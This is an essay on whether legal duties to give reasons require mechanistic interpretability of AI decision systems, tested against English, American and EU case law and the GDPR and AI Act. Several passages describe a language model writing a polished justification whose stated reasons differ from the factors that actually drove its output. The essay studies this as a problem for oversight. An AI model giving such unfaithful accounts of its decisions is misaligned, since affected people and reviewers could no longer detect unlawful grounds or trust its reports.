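# Human Decision-Makers as a Standard for AI Explanation in Law

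## The argument and its terms

In most legal systems, courts and public bodies have a duty to give reasons for at least some of their decisions. This duty developed for human officials, and it does not require them to explain what happened in their brains. Public bodies now also use AI systems in such decisions, including neural networks whose workings even their builders cannot fully describe. Some scholars think nobody needs an account of a network's workings, because nobody needs one of an official's brain. This is the analogy argument. If it is right, legal explanation does not need mechanistic interpretability, the research that explains a network's output by the internal features and computations that caused it.

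*What's in the Box?* (Olsen, Slosser and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from Danish welfare law in which a claimant, Parent A, cares for a sick child at home and asks the municipality to make up the lost earnings. The statute provides for compensation where a child under 18 has a substantial and permanent impairment, or a "serious, chronic or long-term illness". Home care must also be a necessary consequence of the child's condition, and it must be most expedient for the mother or father to give it. The municipality refuses on the ground that the illness is not serious within the meaning of the statute.

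If a caseworker made the decision, the municipality must send Parent A a letter explaining the refusal. According to Olsen and colleagues, the letter should give the legislative grounds, the key facts, and the main connections between the two, including any points of interpretation or discretion that affected the decision. It might refer to a list of qualifying illnesses, explain how this child's illness differs from them, and add that a note from the family doctor could change the outcome. It would not describe the caseworker's neurons, upbringing or training. Parent A can use the letter to work out what to dispute, and an appeal body can use it to check the refusal against the statute.

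Now suppose that a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it, wrote the same letter word for word. Does the municipality then owe Parent A anything more than the letter? Olsen and colleagues mostly considered a milder arrangement, in which software writes a draft and a caseworker reviews it and makes the decision. The question is harder if the caseworker signs without reading closely, or if there is no caseworker.

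### Four kinds of reason

Stated reasons are the ones the decision-maker gives in the letter. Operative reasons are the factors that in fact produced the refusal, whether or not anyone stated them. The two may be the same, but the tone of the application may instead have irritated the caseworker, who then looked for a ground to refuse. Software can go wrong in a comparable way. Olsen and colleagues point out that an algorithm trained on past cases may pick up on the claimant's gender or income, or even on characteristic punctuation in the case notes, because these happen to predict past outcomes. None of these is a valid ground in law, but the letter could read exactly the same whether or not the algorithm relied on them.

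A justifying reason is a consideration of law or fact that supports the decision, regardless of who made it or how. If the child's illness falls outside the statutory category, that fact supports the refusal even if the caseworker never considered it. A motivating reason is a consideration that the decision-maker took to favour the decision and acted on. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, illustrate the difference with a man who gives blood because the transfusion service will test it for a disease he fears he has. His wish to be tested explains why he gave blood but does not justify it, since his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk.

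Babic and colleagues treat motivating reasons as causes of action, but "operative" is still useful as a separate, wider term. Tiredness can lead a caseworker to refuse, but no caseworker thinks tiredness counts in favour of refusing, so it is operative without being motivating. The wider term also lets us ask what produced a language model's output without first deciding whether the model has motives.

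### The four premises

With these terms in place, the analogy argument runs as follows:

1. Courts and other reviewing bodies accept officials' stated reasons without an account of what happened in the officials' brains.
2. They are right to do so, because a legal explanation justifies a decision and does not describe a mechanism.
3. AI systems can give such reasons about as reliably as people can.
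4. Decision-makers that are equally opaque deserve equal standards.

Therefore, mechanistic interpretability is unnecessary for legal explanation.

This argument is reconstructed from several authors, who rely on different steps. Premise 1 is a claim about existing practice and looks sound as a generalisation. Babic and colleagues give the example of American appeal judges, who review the reasons in the trial judge's opinion without trying to find out what really motivated the trial judge. They allow for extreme exceptions, such as evidence of a bribe. Premise 2 turns the practice into a principle, and the argument depends mostly on it. Olsen and colleagues defend it by remarking that an account of the software's inner workings would satisfy Parent A no better than a biologist's comments on the caseworker's brain.

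Premise 3 is an empirical claim, and its word "reliably" is ambiguous. It could mean that AI systems regularly produce reasons that legally justify their decisions, or that they regularly report their operative reasons. A self-report is a decision-maker's own account of why it decided as it did, and its faithfulness is the degree to which it names the operative reasons. A model's letter to Parent A could justify the decision very well but have low faithfulness. Many language models also write a chain of thought, which is working that comes before the answer and looks like a record of the operative reasons. Establishing whether it is one requires experiments.

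Which reading matters depends on what an explanation is for, and defenders of equal treatment disagree about that. Slosser and Olsen (2025), in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, need only the first reading. They care only about the quality of the justifying reasons, because what moved a human official may have nothing to do with what justifies the decision. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, also recommend holding AI systems to a standard similar to the one people meet, at least for now. But they define an explanation as a description, in terms a person can follow, of how a decision-maker went from particular inputs to a particular conclusion. It should let an observer determine how far a given input influenced the output. It might answer whether a different input would have changed the decision, or why two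 similar-looking cases came out differently. By that definition, a letter that justified Parent A's refusal perfectly but left out the effect of the punctuation would be a bad explanation, whoever wrote it. So one can accept premise 4 in full and still reject premise 2.

The usual support for premise 4 is the claim that human minds and neural networks are opaque in the same sense, so opacity counts equally against both. Sarid and Ben-Zvi, in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State* (2023), named this claim "universal inscrutability" and rejected it. Anyone who accepts it will regard a special demand on AI as a double standard, because it asks for more transparency from an AI system than from a person who makes the same decision. But "opaque" covers two different facts about people. Nobody can read a decision off a caseworker's neurons, and caseworkers may also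 be mistaken about why they decided as they did. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other, and a network might resemble a person in only one of these respects.

None of the four premises mentions answerability. To be answerable for a decision is to face questions about it, be held to the reasons given, and bear consequences if those reasons fail. A caseworker is answerable to some extent, and so is the municipality. Olsen and colleagues consider the municipality's responsibility enough, since Parent A can still ask it questions in ordinary language. A critic can accept all four premises and still object that the model's letter lacks a person who is answerable for it, which the caseworker's letter had.

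### Unnecessary for whom?

The conclusion is also ambiguous, because "unnecessary" can mean three things. The first is that the law does not require a mechanistic account, which depends on the duty to give reasons and on explanation rights, the legal claims a person has to an account of why a body, or its software, decided as it did. The second is that the affected person does not need one. Parent A wants to know whether to appeal and on what ground, and a good letter may be enough for that. The third is that nobody who checks the decision needs one, including the appeal body, the municipality's own auditors and the engineers who maintain the system. An auditor who suspects that punctuation has been determining the outcome of welfare claims could use information that would only confuse Parent A. The four premises mainly concern the first two meanings. To establish the third, the argument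 has to show that other methods would find such a fault.

Parent A's case is also a fairly easy one for the analogy argument. Sarid and Ben-Zvi object only to algorithms whose predictions nobody can independently verify when they are received. A facial recognition system may be just as opaque, but a person can check its result by comparing the two photographs. The refusal of Parent A's claim can partly be checked too, because a second reader can compare the medical evidence with the statute and reach a view. A court cannot check a prediction that a defendant will reoffend on bail in this way when it has to act on it. So even if the analogy argument succeeds for the welfare letter, it may not succeed for the risk score.

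### What mechanistic interpretability does

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units joined by weighted connections, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good enough. Nobody writes down the resulting rules, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover them by examining the network's internals. They look in the activity of the units for features, patterns that correspond to something a person would recognise, such as the mention of a chronic disease, and trace how some features affect others on the way to the output. They test their account by suppressing or strengthening a feature and checking whether the output changes as predicted. A complete analysis of Parent A's refusal would show whether the medical evidence or the punctuation had made the difference. Legal writers often have in mind a different kind of explanation tool, such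 as LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around a single decision without examining its internals. Babic and colleagues object that such a model does not hold for the next applicant, because a linear model that fits a nonlinear network around one decision cannot fit it everywhere.

No such complete account is available for large models. Babic and colleagues, writing in 2026, call these models "undoubtedly black boxes" and think it exceedingly difficult to explain their inner workings. A Canadian bill of 2022 would have required a system's owner to produce the "reasons or principal factors" behind a prediction, and they doubt that anyone could do this for a modern language model. They mainly criticize tools like LIME, however, and mention mechanistic work only in passing. Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, a commentary that admires the mechanistic research,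 calls the field nascent and expects limits to the explainability of any neural network, because people grow networks more than they design them. The lack of a complete account gives the analogy argument only limited support. It does count against a law that made a full mechanistic account a condition of using a large model, since nobody could comply. But people may need information that is difficult to get, and a partial finding can be enough. Good evidence that punctuation had tipped the decision would give Parent A grounds for appeal even if the rest of the network remained unexplained.

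### Early versions

By 2017, Peter Norvig, then Google's research director, had publicly made the comparison with people at an event at the University of New South Wales in Sydney. Computerworld's *Google's research chief questions value of 'Explainable AI'* quotes him as saying that people decide first and produce an explanation when someone asks, and that this "may not be the true explanation". He credited the finding to cognitive psychologists. Peng (2017), in *The Machines Learn But We Don't*, quoted the remark on 10 July 2017 and thought this part of it reasonable. Norvig expected machine learning to eventually work the same way, with one system trained to give answers and another to supply explanations for them.

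Norvig gave the example of a lender, human or machine, that refuses a loan and says the applicant had too little collateral. That may be the right explanation, or the real ground may have been skin colour, and the applicant cannot tell which from the explanation. Norvig therefore did not accept stated reasons as good enough. He proposed looking at the lender's decisions over a wide variety of cases, which can reveal a bias that no single decision shows. This supports the conclusion of the analogy argument, because he would check outputs rather than inner workings. But it also gives a reason to be uneasy about premise 2, since courts may have been too ready to accept people's explanations if those explanations are so poor.

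Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, is the other well-known figure on this side, because of remarks he made in 2018. Data Science Central's blog post *Why I agree with Geoff Hinton* reports that he dismissed the need for explainable AI and that a range of experts thought he was wrong. The post defends him by arguing that laws against discrimination already apply whatever the medium. It does not discuss human self-knowledge, so Norvig is the better source for the comparison with humans. By 2021 the position was familiar enough to appear in a survey of the field, *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, which describes the view that regulators should judge neural networks purely by their performance, because people's explanations are stories made up afterwards for an audience. The survey adds that few share this view.

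In the legal literature, Slosser and Olsen agree that people retrofit explanations to their own decisions, and they count this among the main reasons legal systems came to require explained and reviewable decisions. On their account, a reviewer only has to check whether the written reasons support the result, without trusting the official's insight into their own mind, and can do this just as well when a machine wrote the reasons. But this check could miss the discrimination in Norvig's loan example, where skin colour decided the matter. The stated reason, too little collateral, would justify refusing a loan and may well be true of the applicant.

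## What the law asks of judges and officials

None of the leading cases requires an account of what happened in the official's brain, which supports that part of Premise 1. Its claim that courts accept stated reasons is too simple. Judges usually take stated reasons at face value, but they sometimes check whether those were the real reasons, and they have overturned decisions because they were not.

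### Why officials give reasons at all

Officials often have no legal duty to explain their decisions. In *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017), the UK Supreme Court confirmed that English public authorities have no general duty to give reasons under judge-made common law. Most such duties come from statutes and regulations, which cover only some decisions. English councils have long had to explain why they refuse planning permission, because the applicant can appeal, but they had to summarise their reasons for granting it only from 2003 to 2013. The government then dropped that requirement as burdensome, pointing out that planning officers' reports usually contained more detail. Some private bodies must also give reasons, such as American lenders that refuse credit.

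Judges add a duty to give reasons where fairness requires one. The UK Supreme Court relied on *Doody*, an earlier House of Lords case about a prisoner serving a mandatory life sentence for murder. The Home Secretary decided how long such prisoners had to serve before the Parole Board could consider releasing them. A prisoner who knew only the facts of his offence and the length of the term had almost no way to tell whether the decision was flawed. The House of Lords therefore required the Home Secretary to disclose his reasoning.

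Reasons also help people who don't intend to sue. People who take part in a planning decision feel aggrieved if nobody tells them why they lost, and developers and objectors want to know how the council will treat the next application. The judges in *Dover* also linked the duty to give reasons to open justice, the principle that people should be able to see justice being done.

A written statement can serve all these purposes, which supports premise 1. But in the prisoner's case the statement also has to be roughly true, because it can reveal a mistake in the Home Secretary's thinking only if the reasons it gives resemble the ones he decided on. If a civil servant who knew nothing of his thinking drafted a flawless justification, the prisoner could not use it to find the mistake.

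### When reasons are good enough

The standard English test comes from the House of Lords' *South Bucks District Council and another v. Porter* (2004). Mrs Porter, a 62-year-old Romany woman, had lived since 1985 in a mobile home on land she owned in the Green Belt, countryside where policy allowed such development only in "very special circumstances". She had never had planning permission. In 2002 a planning inspector allowed her to stay because she was a gipsy, had no alternative site in the area and was chronically ill. The Court of Appeal quashed his decision and demanded a much fuller analysis of why her hardship should override planning policy, but the House of Lords restored it.

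Lord Brown, who gave the leading speech, summarised what earlier judges had required. Reasons must be intelligible and adequate. They must let the reader understand why the official decided as he did, what he concluded on the main disputed issues, and how he resolved any question of law or fact. They must not leave substantial doubt about whether he made a legal error, for instance by misunderstanding a policy or failing to reach a rational decision on relevant grounds. They can be short, since the parties already know the dispute. A challenger must show that inadequate reasons caused real prejudice. Lord Brown also approved an earlier judge's question of whether the letter leaves "genuine as opposed to forensic doubt" about what the official decided and why.

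This falls well short of a full account of how the inspector reached his decision. He had to make a value judgement about whether the hardship was extreme enough to justify the environmental harm, and the House of Lords let him name the considerations without explaining how much weight he gave each. The Court of Appeal had complained that he did not mention that Mrs Porter's occupation was unlawful. Lord Brown replied that the inspector obviously knew this, since he had recorded the planning history, and that it was not a main issue. An official can therefore meet the duty with an incomplete list of what he considered. If the same standard applied to Parent A's letter, the municipality would not have to supply a causal history of the refusal, whoever or whatever drafted the letter.

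Lord Brown did, however, treat the inspector's letter as evidence of the inspector's thinking. He granted that others might have decided differently but saw "no mystery as to what moved the inspector", and nobody in the case had suggested that the inspector had other reasons. He also quoted Lord Bridge, who had feared in an earlier planning case that excessive legalism would test officials' "skill in draftsmanship rather than the substance of their reasoning". Lord Bridge meant that courts should not punish officials for clumsy letters when their reasoning was sound. The opposite risk, that a well-written letter hides poor reasoning, is greater with a language model, which can draft a polished letter for almost any outcome.

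In *Dover*, the council had issued no formal statement of reasons. A developer wanted to build 521 homes and a retirement village in a protected landscape where national policy allowed major development only in exceptional circumstances. The council's planning officers wrote a report of about 135 pages recommending permission for 365 homes, which would spare the most exposed ground. The developer's consultants said this cut would reduce the land's value from £5.85 million to minus £3.03 million and make the scheme unviable. The council's own advisers disagreed. In June 2013 the planning committee voted to permit all 521 homes.

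Nobody disputed that the council had broken environmental regulations by failing to publish its main reasons. The minutes recorded that supporters believed effective screening could minimise the harm to the landscape. They did not record why members rejected their officers' opinion that screening would be largely ineffective, or why they preferred the developer's view of the finances. The UK Supreme Court quashed the planning permission because these gaps left a substantial doubt about whether the members had understood the key issues.

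The council's barrister argued that the council could supply its reasons retrospectively. The judges rejected this and noted the difficulty of reconstructing the committee's "operative reasons" from the minutes. The minutes gave the views of three named supporters, and nobody could safely assume that the rest of the majority shared them. The regulations required the reasoning of the committee as a whole, which examining one councillor's brain could not have revealed. This supports premise 1, because courts already expect reasons from bodies that have no single mind, and they look for them in reports, minutes and decision letters.

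### Whose reasons count

Another rule of American federal law comes from a dispute about company shares. A utility holding company could not reorganise without approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the country's securities markets. While the Commission was considering successive plans, the company's managers bought 12,407 of its preferred shares. The Commission found no fraud but refused to let the managers exchange these shares for stock in the new company, as other shareholders could. It based the refusal on principles of fairness that it believed the courts had already established for people in positions of trust.

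In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court held that judges must assess an agency's order on the grounds on which the record shows the agency acted. The Commission had based its order on a prohibition it believed the courts had established, but the Court found that they had established no such prohibition. The Commission also argued that its long experience with reorganisations justified a strict rule. Congress had given it broad powers, which might well have allowed it to adopt such a rule. But it had not done so when it made the order, so the Court would not uphold the order on that ground.

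The Commission reconsidered the matter and reached the same result by relying on its experience and on the statute. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld that decision in its second judgment, in 1947, and added that an agency must state its basis clearly enough that judges do not have to guess at it.

The 1943 rule applies to federal agencies but not to trial judges or Congress. If a trial judge reaches the right result for a wrong reason, an appeal court will normally affirm it. Stack (2007) notes in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that the Supreme Court also regularly upholds legislation on grounds that Congress never stated. The idea that only the quality of the justification matters therefore fits American judges and legislators better than American officials. Babic and colleagues illustrated premise 1 with appeals from trial judges. If they had chosen a federal agency, the justification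 would have had to be the agency's own as well as sound.

In *Chenery*, the Court required the agency to do its own reasoning and put it on the record, and it accepted that record as the place to look for the agency's reasons. But it did not search for hidden motives or ask whether the commissioners had wanted all along to stop the managers from profiting and had simply tried a second legal route when the first one failed.

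The US Supreme Court applied the same approach in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), after the federal road-safety agency dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The agency had to show a rational connection between the facts it had found and the choice it made. It had never considered requiring airbags alone, and the Court would not accept an explanation that the agency's lawyers devised for the litigation.

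In European Union law, Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts to state the reasons on which they are based. The Charter of Fundamental Rights also makes the administration's obligation to give reasons part of the right to good administration. Under the settled case law of the Court of Justice, an institution must set out its reasoning clearly enough for the people affected to understand the measure and for the Court to review it. An institution can satisfy this duty even if the Court later rejects its reasons as incorrect.

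### Questioning the Secretary

The American case closest to premise 1 arose after the Secretary of Agriculture set maximum rates for the agencies that sold animals at the Kansas City stockyards. The agencies fought him for years, and over half a million dollars in disputed charges accumulated with the trial court. That court let the agencies question the Secretary about how he had reached his conclusions. They asked whom he had consulted and how thoroughly he had studied the record, which ran to 1,340 printed pages and thousands of pages of exhibits. They also emphasized that he had disregarded a memorandum in which one of his own officials had urged points in their favour.

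In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the trial court should never have allowed the Secretary of Agriculture to be questioned about how he reached his decision. Justice Frankfurter wrote that questioning a judge this way would destroy judicial responsibility, and that the administrative process deserved equal respect because the Secretary's proceeding resembled a judicial one. He thus extended to officials a protection that judges already had. Under the analogy argument, that protection would also extend to machines.

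His grounds do not apply so easily to machines. He wanted courts and agencies to respect each other's independence, and he assumed that Cabinet officers, like judges, have the conscience and intellectual discipline to decide a case fairly despite holding strong views. He never claimed that the Secretary's thinking was unknowable or that the testimony was worthless. He even observed that, according to the testimony, the Secretary had handled the enormous record much as judges do. Software has no independence like an agency's to protect, and nobody has yet shown that it deserves the same assumption of fairness.

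A defender of the analogy argument could answer that the agency keeps its independence whatever tools it uses, and that litigants might overburden it with repeated demands to inspect its systems. That is a good reason to limit inspections, but the results of an inspection would still be relevant. In *Morgan*, the judges used other evidence to assess how the Secretary had decided. The market agencies accused him of bias because he had written to the *New York Times* to criticise an earlier ruling in the case. The U.S. Supreme Court examined the letter and concluded that it did not disqualify him.

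The Secretary had fixed the rates in 1933 and was supposed to reconsider them in light of later conditions. Justice Roberts, dissenting, pointed out that the new findings kept the old rates exactly and, with one immaterial exception, repeated the old cost figures to the fourth decimal place. He thought it plain that the Secretary had not really considered the increased costs. The majority read the same record and disagreed. Neither side needed the Secretary's testimony to argue about whether he had actually reasoned as he stated.

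### Verdicts without reasons

A jury in an English or American criminal trial can send someone to prison for life without giving reasons. This is a better example than a caseworker's letter for the view that law can manage without an account of how a decision came about, because the letter at least states reasons.

The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights considered jury verdicts given without reasons in *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010). A Belgian jury had convicted Richard Taxquet of murdering a prominent politician. The presiding judge had put 32 questions to the jury about eight defendants, and the jury convicted Taxquet by answering yes to a handful of brief questions about him. The Grand Chamber held that the right to a fair trial does not oblige jurors to give reasons, but that the accused and the public must be able to understand the verdict. The judge's directions on the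 law and the evidence, precise questions to the jury, and a proper avenue of appeal can help with this. The Grand Chamber found Taxquet's trial unfair. The questions about him did not refer to the specific circumstances of his case, so he could not tell why the jury had found him guilty, and he could not appeal on the facts.

*Taxquet* supports premise 1 as far as the brain is concerned, since none of these safeguards describes what went on in a juror's head. It gives less support to the idea that an unexplained decision is acceptable on its own. The jury's silence is tolerable because a judge has explained the legal steps in open court, the questions divide the verdict into parts, and a higher court may be able to correct the result. The example of juries therefore does not justify giving a court an unexplained risk score without safeguards of comparable strength.

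### When judges look behind the reasons

In the 1960s, officials planned to run a six-lane motorway through Overton Park, a 342-acre park in Memphis. Federal statutes barred the Secretary of Transportation from funding a road through a public park if a "feasible and prudent" alternative existed. The Secretary approved the route without explaining why he thought there was no such alternative. When local residents and conservation groups sued, the government produced affidavits, written for the lawsuit, to show that he had made the decision himself and that the facts supported it. The plaintiffs suspected that he had merely followed the city council. They asked to question a former highway administrator who had taken part in the decision, but the lower courts refused because they thought the law forbade them to probe an official's mental processes.

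In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court dismissed the affidavits as "post hoc" rationalisations and sent the case back for the trial court to review the record that the Secretary had in front of him when he decided. If the trial court could not tell from the record which factors he had considered, it could require the officials to testify. Courts should usually avoid such questioning, and where officials made findings at the time of the decision, a challenger must first make "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior". Here they had made none, so questioning them might be the only effective way to review the decision. The Secretary could write formal findings instead, but the Supreme Court warned that these too would partly be a rationalisation after the event, and that the trial court would need to read them critically.

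*Overton Park* qualifies *Morgan*. Officials who give reasons when they decide can normally keep their deliberations private, but those who give none may have to explain themselves in court. Whether courts accept an official's reasons thus depends partly on when the official gave them. An official who explains a decision afterward, with a lawsuit to win, can look for a justification that played no part in it. A model's later explanation of an output can also cite reasons that played no part in producing it, even without any motive to mislead.

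Few challengers can use the bad-faith exception, because they must make a strong showing of bad faith without being allowed to examine the official's thinking. *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) is the best-known case in which challengers succeeded. The Secretary of Commerce had decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. His stated reason was that the Department of Justice had requested the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The Supreme Court accepted that he had the power to add the question and that the evidence before him could support the choice, but it sent the decision back because the stated reason appeared to be a pretext.

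The evidence came largely from the government's own files. The Secretary had wanted the question from the time he took office, and the voting-rights rationale appeared only late in the process. His staff had looked for another department to request the data, and he had then approached the Attorney General himself. Some officials gave depositions, though the Supreme Court had blocked an order that the Secretary himself testify. Chief Justice Roberts accepted that officials often have unstated motives as well as stated ones, and that courts should not reject a decision for that alone. But he found that the explanation here did not match what the documents showed about how the decision was made. The case shows that courts can review an explanation in this way, but it does not show that they often do. Four justices dissented from this part of the ruling, and Justice Thomas thought it was the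 first time the Court had invalidated an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate rationale.

The case is still awkward for the analogy argument. The Secretary offered a reason that could in principle justify his choice, and the Court held that the choice was reasonable on the evidence. He should have won if a legal explanation needed only to justify the result.

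The decision-maker's actual reason matters even more in jury selection. American prosecutors can remove a limited number of prospective jurors for almost any reason, without showing cause, but since *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986) they may not do so because of race. If a defendant objects and offers some evidence of discrimination, the prosecutor must give a race-neutral reason. The judge must then decide whether the prosecutor actually acted on that reason, because a plausible reason is not enough.

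In *Foster v. Chatman* (2016), the Supreme Court had unusually good evidence about whether prosecutors' stated reasons were their real ones. Georgia prosecutors had removed every Black prospective juror from the 1987 murder trial of Timothy Foster, a Black teenager, and gave a list of reasons for each removal. The trial judge believed them. Many years later, Foster obtained the prosecution's file under the state's public-records law. Someone had highlighted the names of the Black prospective jurors on copies of the jury list, and the file contained a separate list of "definite NO's" that included them. The prosecutor had told the trial judge that removing one of them, Marilyn Garrett, was a last-minute choice, but her name was already on that list. He had also said she was too close in age to Foster, but she was 34, and he had accepted younger white jurors. The Court found that race had been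 a substantial motive for removing her and one other juror.

The judges in these cases drew on documents, timing, comparison with similar cases and, more reluctantly, questioning. Neither the comparison of Garrett with white jurors nor the comparison of cost figures in Justice Roberts's dissent in *Morgan* required access to anyone's private thoughts. Peter Norvig's proposal to examine a lender's decisions across many applicants relies on the same kind of comparison. But Foster lost in the trial court when his lawyers had only the prosecutors' answers, and he won after he got the prosecutors' working notes. These were an internal record that the prosecutors had never meant him to see, though they were not brain data. A court that has only a model's final letter is in much the same position as Foster's trial judge.

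### Brain scans in court

Lawyers have also tried to put brain data before a court. In *United States v. Semrau* (2012), a federal appeal court considered the case of Lorne Semrau, a psychologist whom the government accused of defrauding public health insurance programmes. His defence depended on whether he had meant to bill honestly. He hired a company to test whether he was telling the truth about this, using functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures changes in blood flow in the brain. The company's founder was ready to testify that the scans indicated Semrau was generally truthful.

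The trial court excluded the testimony and the appeal court agreed. Nobody knew how often the method went wrong outside the laboratory, and scientists in the field had not accepted it for real-life use. The expert could say that Semrau had been truthful overall, but not whether he had been truthful on any particular question. Semrau had also arranged the tests without telling the prosecution, so bad results would have done him little harm.

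The judges objected to a weak test and did not hold that brain evidence is irrelevant in principle. The magistrate judge who first considered the matter said such evidence might become admissible with better testing and wider scientific acceptance. Semrau was a defendant, not an official explaining a decision, and for officials the rule in *Morgan* would remain an obstacle even if the scanner worked. Still, the case weakens an inference that the analogy argument relies on. Courts manage without neural evidence about people partly because there is no reliable way to get it, so we cannot infer from their practice whether they would ignore a reliable method of examining a network.

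Premise 1 should therefore read: courts do not require an account of what happened in an official's brain, and they normally presume that reasons given at the time of a decision are genuine, but they can reject those reasons when other evidence contradicts them. The presumption is strong, and most people who challenge a decision never obtain anything like the prosecutors' notes in *Foster*. The revised premise still counts against a rule requiring a mechanistic explanation for every automated refusal, since no caseworker has to supply the equivalent. But it gives no reason to exclude mechanistic evidence if Parent A can show that the ground stated in the letter did not produce the refusal.

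## What the law asks when a decision is automated

Some lawmakers have written separate rules for automated decisions, and others have a single rule that sets out what it means for people and for scoring systems. Under the analogy argument, they would instead apply the duties of human officials to automated decisions unchanged. Depending on the rule, somebody must explain the grounds of the decision, the software's part in it, or the procedure the software followed. None of the rules discussed below requires mechanistic interpretability, but European data protection law and American credit law both require a true account of what produced the decision, which is more than premise 2 allows for.

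### The European right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, gives people two rights over decisions made by a machine alone that they don't have over decisions made by a human employee. The first, in Article 22, is a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. There are exceptions where a contract requires the decision, legislation authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Someone who consented or wanted the contract can still ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the result. The second, in Article 15(1)(h), is a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

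Scholars disagreed for years about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Its preamble mentions "an explanation of the decision reached", but the safeguards listed in Article 22 do not include one. According to Loredan's dissertation, *The Legal Architecture of Explainability-by-Design*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) unexpectedly resolved the debate in February 2025.

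In the case behind the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-scoring company, had found her not creditworthy enough. When she asked how the company had reached this result, it replied that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and it sent her a score that showed very good credit standing. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough. The company added nothing, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the company had met its obligation. CK then went to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which saw clear signs that the company's information was false.

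In this documented case, the explanation sent to CK could not have justified the operator's refusal, let alone described the reasons for it. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the company should give CK the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her check all this, the company should also list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required all of this.

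The CJEU held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach the result. The word "actually" matters for the analogy argument because it means a company could not comply by writing a sound justification for a refusal that its software had reached on another basis. If the Vienna court confirmed that the real profile differed from the one CK had received, the company would have to explain how it had produced the real one.

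The judges ruled that a company cannot meet its duty by handing over a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. They had earlier described the right as one to an explanation of "the functioning of the mechanism involved", which could sound like a demand for a model's internals. But a complete mechanistic analysis of a neural network would fail for the same reason as a formula if a company simply passed it on to someone like CK. An engineer could use such an analysis to write the short explanation she is owed.

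The judges added that a complicated system does not excuse a company from explaining it. This rule could be hard to follow. Loredan describes reverse-engineering a particular decision by a deep neural network as impractical. The CJEU did not discuss what a company should do if it cannot find out which principles its network applied. On the face of the ruling, the company would be in breach unless it chose a simpler system or found a better way to study the one it has.

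For credit profiles, the CJEU suggested a way to comply without examining the system's inner workings. The Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have changed the result. For instance, the company might rerun the system with a different age and tell her that an otherwise identical applicant five years older would have passed. This answer would be true of the system and useful to CK, but it would not show how the system combined age with her other data. It would also cover only the changes the company thought to test. In Parent A's case, varying the child's diagnosis would not reveal an effect of punctuation in the case notes.

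The judgment also requires the explanation to contain enough for the person to understand which of their personal data the system used. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The press release has no legal force, but the addition fits the duty to explain the principles applied, because a list of the data alone would not explain them.

The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must receive enough information to check that the decision was based on what the company disclosed. It feared that a company could otherwise send false information undetected. The CJEU did not recognise a separate right to check this. It pointed out that people can verify their personal data under another part of Article 15. However, a person can confirm that her date of birth is correct without learning whether it counted against her.

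A supervisory authority or court may be able to check a company's explanation. Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied access to information where disclosure would compromise one. The CJEU ruled that such a general exclusion was incompatible with the GDPR. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. The judges presented this as a way to balance competing rights and did not describe it as an audit, but an authority that holds both the formula and the explanation can compare them. The GDPR also empowers supervisory authorities to obtain all the information they need for their tasks. European law thus allows for a short explanation to the person and a more technical one to the authority, and a rule that kept a model's internals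 from CK would not necessarily keep them from the authority.

Within two weeks of the ruling, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), Austria's data protection authority, wrote about it to the trade association for credit-scoring firms. It is less certain how many people the ruling will help. Smith (2025), in *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems*, notes that the GDPR's protection applies only when a decision is solely automated and has a serious effect, and doubts that the ruling will close the gap between the right as written and its enforcement. Smith also warns that explaining one refusal of benefits may reveal nothing about biased data behind the whole system.

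The "solely" condition is harder to avoid than it looks. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU (2023) held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another business draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. Loredan reads "solely" to mean without meaningful human involvement. The municipality would therefore have a poor defence if a caseworker had signed Parent A's letter without reading it. If she had read the file and reached her own view, the decision would fall outside these articles, even if software had written the first draft.

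### The AI Act and the part that software played

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers some of those mixed decisions. Article 86 applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing creditworthiness and eligibility for essential public benefits, so it could include the software in Parent A's case. The affected person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

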